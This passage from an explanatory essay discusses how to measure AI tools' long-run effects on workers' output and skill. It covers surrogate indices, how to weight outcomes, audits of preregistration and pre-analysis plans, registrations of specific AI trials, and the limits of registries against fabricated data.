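Suppose that S and S̄ both start at 1, so she produces 1 without AI. If α is 0.9, β is 0.5, γ is 0.2, and she sets u at 0.5, her output immediately rises to 1.15. But as her skill drifts towards 0.5, her output falls towards 0.775. If κ is 0.1, her output drops below 1 after about five years.

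Whether AI is worthwhile then depends on how far ahead someone looks. *The Capability Transfer* uses a discount rate of 33% a year for a manager with a three-year horizon and 10% for a worker. With the invented values above, the manager would count AI as a 6% gain in output and the worker would count it as a 4% loss, even if they agreed on every measurement.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast skills fade, which short trials can't measure well. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, lower productivity becomes impossible as the rate of forgetting approaches zero.

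### Predicting effects that arrive after the trial

To estimate long-run effects without waiting years for them, researchers can use a surrogate index, a method proposed by the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang. It has three steps:

1. Researchers take older data that contain both early measures, such as draft quality after three months, and the later outcome, such as unaided skill after two years. They fit a model that predicts the later outcome from the early measures.
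2. They use the model to predict the later outcome for each person in the new trial.
3. They compare the average prediction for people with AI with the average for those without it.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this method. Assignment to the treatment must be as good as random, given what the researchers know about people. The early measures must capture every way the treatment affects the later outcome. The relation between the early measures and the later outcome must be the same in the old data and the new trial.

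The method can work well when these assumptions are reasonable. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), predictions made after the first month were indistinguishable from the actual effect on revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studied experiments at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of running more, shorter tests probably outweighs the loss of reliability. But a company that has run hundreds of similar tests can check its predictions against what happened later, and nobody has a comparable record for the effect of a new AI tool on skill.

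The older data may also be misleading because people did the work themselves. Suppose that, before AI, lawyers whose drafts were 1 SD better after three months were 0.5 SD more skilled two years later. If AI improves drafts by 0.4 SD, the index predicts a skill gain of 0.2 SD. But better drafts may no longer indicate that a lawyer is learning, since the improvement may come only from the tool. If she loses practice, her skill could fall despite the predicted gain. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a short-run gain with a long-run loss as the "surrogate paradox".

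The paper also warns that unmeasured differences between people can distort the relation found in older data. Motivated lawyers may both write better drafts and learn more, so the old data would exaggerate the effect of better drafts on skill. Adding an early unaided test to the model would help, because it measures learning more directly. But the test can't predict what happens if the vendor replaces the AI or lawyers start delegating more. A team should therefore register a later test for at least some participants and treat the index as a forecast to check against the later results.

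### Who should choose the weights

Researchers have good reasons to choose the weights themselves. They know which measures are reliable, and they can commit to weights before seeing the results. In the Ghanaian trial, for example, the researchers had noted that the number of days with visitors was a less informative measure of social distancing. Lau showed that the gain became significant at the 5% level only if that measure and one other were given little enough weight and their effects were assumed to be more biased. If nobody fixes the weights, a vendor can emphasize output while a critic emphasizes skill.

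Researchers have no special authority to decide how much lost skill is worth. An employer receives the extra output, while a worker bears much of the loss of skill if she later needs a job without AI. Clients may care more about rare mistakes than about either. Many technology companies combine effects into what *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "overall evaluation criterion", a single measure for deciding whether a change succeeded. A company can reasonably choose such a measure for its own decisions, but its choice doesn't bind its employees.

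Lau allows for this disagreement with a model in which readers have their own weights. Fedchenko argues that results for separate outcomes are more informative than an index and that anyone who does use an index should report its weights. Researchers can go further by showing which weights would change the verdict. Suppose a trial finds a gain of 0.4 SD in output and a loss of 0.2 SD in skill, with independent errors and standard errors of 0.1. If skill has a weight of w and output a weight of 1 − w, the combined effect is

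0.4(1 − w) − 0.2w.

The estimate is positive if w, the weight on skill, is below two thirds. A two-sided test at the 5% level, which allows for sampling error, would show a gain only if w is below about 43%, and a loss only if nearly all the weight is on skill. For weights in between, the verdict is undetermined.

Researchers should choose the weights when several measures are meant to capture the same thing. When outcomes differ in kind, as output and skill do, the people who will use the decision or be affected by it should choose the weights and record them before seeing the results. Publishing both effects, their standard errors and the correlation between the estimates would let anyone who disagrees repeat the calculation with different weights.

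## Do registered plans constrain what researchers report?

Recording outcomes, tests or weights in advance helps only if researchers follow the plan or readers can see where they departed from it. Several teams have checked how often either happens, mostly in economics, political science and psychology.

### Results just past the threshold

P-hacking means trying different analyses, or reporting them selectively, to get a p-value below 0.05. If many researchers do this, published p-values should bunch just below 0.05. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022) looked for this bunching in 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021.

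In one check, they took the 3,870 results in which the ratio of the estimate to its standard error was within 0.5 of 1.96, and compared the share that were significant. That share was about 2 percentage points lower in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among registered trials, it was about 10 points lower in those with an analysis plan than in those without. They also estimated that journals were 2.1 times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant one from registered trials without a plan, and 1.4 times as likely from those with one.

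These results count against the advice of Banerjee and colleagues that the basic registry fields are often enough. But researchers chose whether to attach a plan, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as registered if the entry predated the trial's end, so some researchers could have seen data before registering. Only 29 of the 314 articles described trials registered before the trials began.

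There was also little p-hacking to prevent. About half of all the results were null, and Brodeur and colleagues consider p-hacking relatively rare in economists' randomized trials. But their checks can't detect every kind of selective reporting. If a trial finds a clear gain in output and a clear loss of skill, both with p-values of 0.001, reporting only the gain doesn't cause p-values to bunch near 0.05.

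### What plans leave open

Ofosu and Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, read 195 plans that economists and political scientists registered between 2011 and 2016. Most plans defined the main outcome precisely, but few covered what researchers would do if something went wrong.

| What the plan specified | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| How to measure the main outcome | 77% |
| The exact statistical model | 68% |
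| How to calculate standard errors | 37% |
| What to do about missing data or dropouts | 25% |
| What to do about chance imbalances between groups | 20% |
| What to do about people who don't follow their assigned treatment | 13% |
| What to do about outliers | 8% |

Trials of AI at work often have missing data or control participants who use AI. About a third of the patent lawyers didn't complete the final test, and control participants in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilots secretly used AI. A team that hasn't planned for such cases can choose how to handle them after seeing which method gives the better result.

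Ofosu and Posner compared 93 of the plans with the papers that followed. In 61% of cases, researchers reported every primary hypothesis they had registered. The median paper omitted a quarter of all registered hypotheses, primary and secondary. In 18% of papers, researchers tested hypotheses that weren't in the plan, and 82% of those papers didn't disclose this. Researchers changed the statistical model in 14 cases and mentioned the change in one of them.

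By one of Ofosu and Posner's measures, 90% of the plans contained clear hypotheses. But they counted a hypothesis as clear only if it stated the direction of the effect. A plan that predicted a gain in "skill" could therefore pass without defining the word, while a plan to test for either a gain or a loss in unaided skill would fail even if it specified the outcome and every step of the analysis.

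Psychologists have found similar departures. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined early preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, 21 of the 23 papers departed from the plan, and only one fully disclosed the departures. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies were no less likely to report significant results and their effects were no smaller, but their samples were larger, averaging 960 people compared with 537.

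### Registered hypotheses that never reappear

A newer audit, *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026), followed trials for longer. It identified 5,048 hypotheses in 317 trials registered with the American Economic Association between 2015 and 2017. Eight or nine years later, an average of 42% of each trial's hypotheses had publicly available results.

Attaching a plan made little difference to this figure, which was 44% for trials with a plan and about 41% for those without. The number of hypotheses seems to have mattered more. Results were available for 32% of hypotheses in trials that registered more than ten, compared with about 50% in the rest. That is another reason for an AI trial to name only one or two primary outcomes.

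Results are reported less often for hypotheses about who gains and who loses. In the 39 trials that registered such hypotheses, results were available for 54% of the main hypotheses but only 22% of those about differences between people. So when gains and losses cancel out on average, the comparisons that would show them are the most likely to go unreported.

Researchers don't seem to have left out results mainly to hide null findings. About 64% of the results already available were null, compared with about 68% of those that became available after the team sent researchers a partly completed report of their registered hypotheses. This evidence is limited because the additional results came from only 27 trials. Where researchers explained why results were missing, about half of the hypotheses involved treatments that had failed or never happened, or data that nobody had collected.

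### Who checks the plan

A plan can constrain researchers only if someone compares it with the paper. In a 2018 survey by Ofosu and Posner, 39% of researchers who used plans said that a journal's reviewers had mentioned one at least once. *RegCheck* (2026) presents software that can do part of the checking through structured comparisons between registrations and papers.

Such comparisons are easier if the plan includes the analysis code. *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* (Röseler, 2025) shows that a plan written only in words leaves room for p-hacking even when the analysis is a simple correlation. A team can write the code before the trial, test it on simulated data and register it with the plan.

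A registered plan can help readers even when researchers don't follow it. *Its Ariely time* (2024) discusses a psychology paper whose abstract called the study preregistered, although the evidence in the paper didn't come from the registered analyses. The psychology paper didn't mention the discrepancy, but outsiders found it because the registration was public.

### What three AI registrations fixed in advance

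Autor's patent-lawyer trial was registered on May 12, 2025, three days after its listed start. It would therefore not count as preregistered under Brodeur and colleagues' stricter definition. But the lawyers did their first test task about ten days into the trial, so the registry entry almost certainly predates any scores.

The primary outcomes in the entry are the quality of the work, the time it took, the lawyers' own estimates of gains or losses, and their satisfaction. The expected direction is clear because the trial would test whether lawyers using AI wrote better drafts in less time. The later improvement in drafts is therefore a confirmatory finding on a registered outcome.

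The finding that AI improved seniors' unaided judgment but not juniors' has less support in the public entry. The entry distinguishes "junior" from "expert" associates without defining either term, and includes no test for a difference between them. The planned tasks also differ from the ones the lawyers did. The plan was for lawyers to write a draft and then correct two sample drafts in each of two rounds. In the reported trial, they corrected a draft only at the end, without AI.

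The registry entry leaves the fields for secondary outcomes and the smallest detectable effect blank, but readers can estimate the smallest detectable effect. With 350 lawyers, the maximum in the entry, and two thirds of them using AI, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.32 SD. With the 91 who completed the unaided task, the effect would have to be about 0.63 SD to give the same chance, before any adjustment for the lawyers' characteristics.

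The researchers may have had a fuller plan despite these blanks, since the entry carries a notice that some information is unavailable to the public. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to keep a plan private. Hoces de la Guardia (2025), in *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics*, withheld the plan for the audit of missing hypotheses because the researchers being audited could have looked it up. A dated private plan can also become public later, a change the AEA RCT Registry (2025) recorded for another trial in August 2025. Until that happens for the patent-lawyer trial, readers should treat the difference between juniors and seniors as exploratory.

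Shen and Tamkin fixed more of their analysis before their main study of programmers. They registered the rubric for grading the quiz, the rules for disqualifying people and a power calculation. Because they had registered the rubric, they couldn't adjust the grading to widen the gap between the groups. They followed a registered rule when they excluded one of the 53 people who finished, because that person had overlooked part of the quiz and left four questions blank.

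Shen and Tamkin planned for an effect of 0.85 SD. Detecting an effect that size with 80% power takes about 44 people, so 52 was a reasonable number for the average effect but too few to compare smaller groups. They state that they hadn't registered the breakdown by question type, so a reader can treat the overall loss as confirmatory, but the larger gap on questions about finding bugs only as a hypothesis for the next study.

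The registration came after the four pilots, so it couldn't constrain them. A team could keep changing its task until a pilot showed a loss, then register that version. Shen and Tamkin avoid this suspicion by describing all four pilots and the reasons for each change. The changes mostly fixed flaws in the study, such as quiz questions that gave away the answers to other questions.

The law-student trial at the University of Minnesota shows how useful a wrong prediction can be. The researchers were Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Students first wrote a memo summarizing the law, some with AI and some without. Then, without AI, they all answered questions about the material and applied it to a new case. The control group hadn't used AI yet, so these two tasks compare early AI use with none.

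According to the abstract of *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), the researchers had registered the hypothesis that AI would reduce comprehension. They found no reduction, and students who had used AI did better on the new case. Readers can rule out that the researchers designed the prediction to fit a favorable result, but they can't conclude that AI left comprehension unchanged without an equivalence test. The gain on the new case counts as a registered finding only if the plan named that task as an outcome and allowed for a gain.

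Everyone in the trial used AI to revise the final memo. Weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and no group revised without AI. Even if the comparison between weaker and stronger memos had been registered, the trial could not have separated the effect of AI from regression to the mean.

### When the tool changes during the study

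A vendor may update its AI several times during a trial, as Google did with the patent lawyers' assistant. Randomization still makes the comparison fair if both groups keep working throughout, but the measured effect is then an average across several versions of the AI.

If a model is updated during a trial, the sign of the average effect can depend on when the team stops. Suppose people do the same number of tasks each week. The original model lowers the quality of their work by 0.3 SD for four weeks, and then an updated model raises it by 0.15 SD. A team that stops the trial after four weeks finds a loss of 0.3 SD. After 12 weeks the average effect is (4 × −0.3 + 8 × 0.15) / 12, or zero, and after 20 weeks it is a gain of 0.06 SD.

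A plan can prepare for this in several ways:

- **Model versions.** The team records the exact model, settings and date for every task. The plan specifies which changes count as a new tool, such as a new model but not a redesigned menu.
- **Separate estimates.** If the tool changes, the team reports the effect before and after the change as well as the average. This doesn't work for a skill test at the end, because by then everyone with AI has used both versions. To separate their effects on skill, the team could keep a random half of the AI group on the old version.
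- **Dated amendments.** The team adds each change to the end of the plan and leaves the original text alone. Each amendment gives the reason for the change and states whether anyone had already seen results.
- **A stopping rule.** The simplest rule is a fixed date or number of participants. The plan should also cover what happens if the vendor withdraws the model, and someone who hasn't seen the results should apply that rule.

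A team that wants to stop a study early if AI is clearly harming people's skills needs a stricter significance threshold each time it tests the data. If AI has no effect and the team tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points in the study, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each point lowers that chance to 5%.

Researchers who test AI models already use dated amendments. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of published claims, describes plans in which each amendment records whether anyone had seen results. One ambiguous phrase in the plan changed the main finding. The plan set a margin of 2 percentage points but also referred to a claim's own margin "when it states one". The researchers first used a separate margin for each claim, which raised the number of claims below their planning threshold from one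 of the 12 to five. They later revised the five to four and published that figure, then corrected it ten days later because none of the claims included a margin.

*Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports an amendment made three days after registration. The researchers dropped one of the AI models they had planned to test, and they labelled an analysis as exploratory whenever it followed from a problem they discovered later. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, lists the main deviations from its plan but leaves the smaller ones in a dated register that readers must request. A public register would be better, because readers can't judge whether a deviation is minor without seeing it.

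### Acceptance before the results

In a registered report, a journal's reviewers judge the question, the design and the analysis plan before the researchers collect data. If they approve, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers do what they proposed. After the study, reviewers check the paper against the plan.

This removes much of the incentive to find a significant result. That incentive is strong, at least for a paper's main message. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, analysed about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those that used statistics reported only null findings in the abstract. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found many null results, but the two findings are compatible, since a paper can contain dozens of null results and still report a significant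 one in its abstract.

Registered reports suit studies of effects whose direction is uncertain, because the journal commits to publishing before anyone knows whether AI will help or harm. Reviewers can also improve the design before data are collected. In the patent-lawyer trial, they might have asked for an unaided drafting task, or pointed out that a small number of juniors would provide little evidence.

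Journals have had mixed experiences. Ofosu and Posner describe a 2016 special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* in which authors liked the process but the editors decided that its drawbacks outweighed the benefits. A trial at the *Journal of Development Economics* went better, although the organizers found that reviewers struggled to judge papers without results. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that registered reports in psychology contain more results that don't support the hypothesis. This may be because the format reduces selective reporting, but researchers may also choose it for riskier hypotheses.

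The main drawback for AI trials is the delay. If review takes six months, the model in the proposal may be out of date before the trial begins. Researchers could ask reviewers to approve a rule for choosing the model, such as using the vendor's newest version on the day the trial starts.

### What a registry can't verify

A study can have a long registered plan and still make a bad comparison. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticizes a study that compared how informative plans were when written on two registration forms. Most of the plans on one form came from a source that favored informative plans. The study's own 6,247-word registration omitted this.

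Registration also can't show that the data are real. In May 2025, MIT disowned *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper by one of its doctoral students. The paper reported that an AI tool had helped 1,018 scientists at a large US company discover 44% more materials. The best scientists supposedly nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, which would have been important evidence that AI can widen the gap between stronger and weaker workers.

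MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be removed from the public archive that hosted it. The university cited student privacy and didn't publish its findings, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong. But a registry probably wouldn't have caught the problem. Registries record what researchers say they will do and when they said it. Their staff don't visit the company, confirm that the experiment took place or check where the data came from, so someone could register a plan and then invent data that follow it.

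To guard against this, someone other than the researcher has to handle the evidence. The company could confirm in writing that the trial took place and send its records directly to an outside archive. The archive could check a random sample of participants against the company's own files before the researcher analyses anything.
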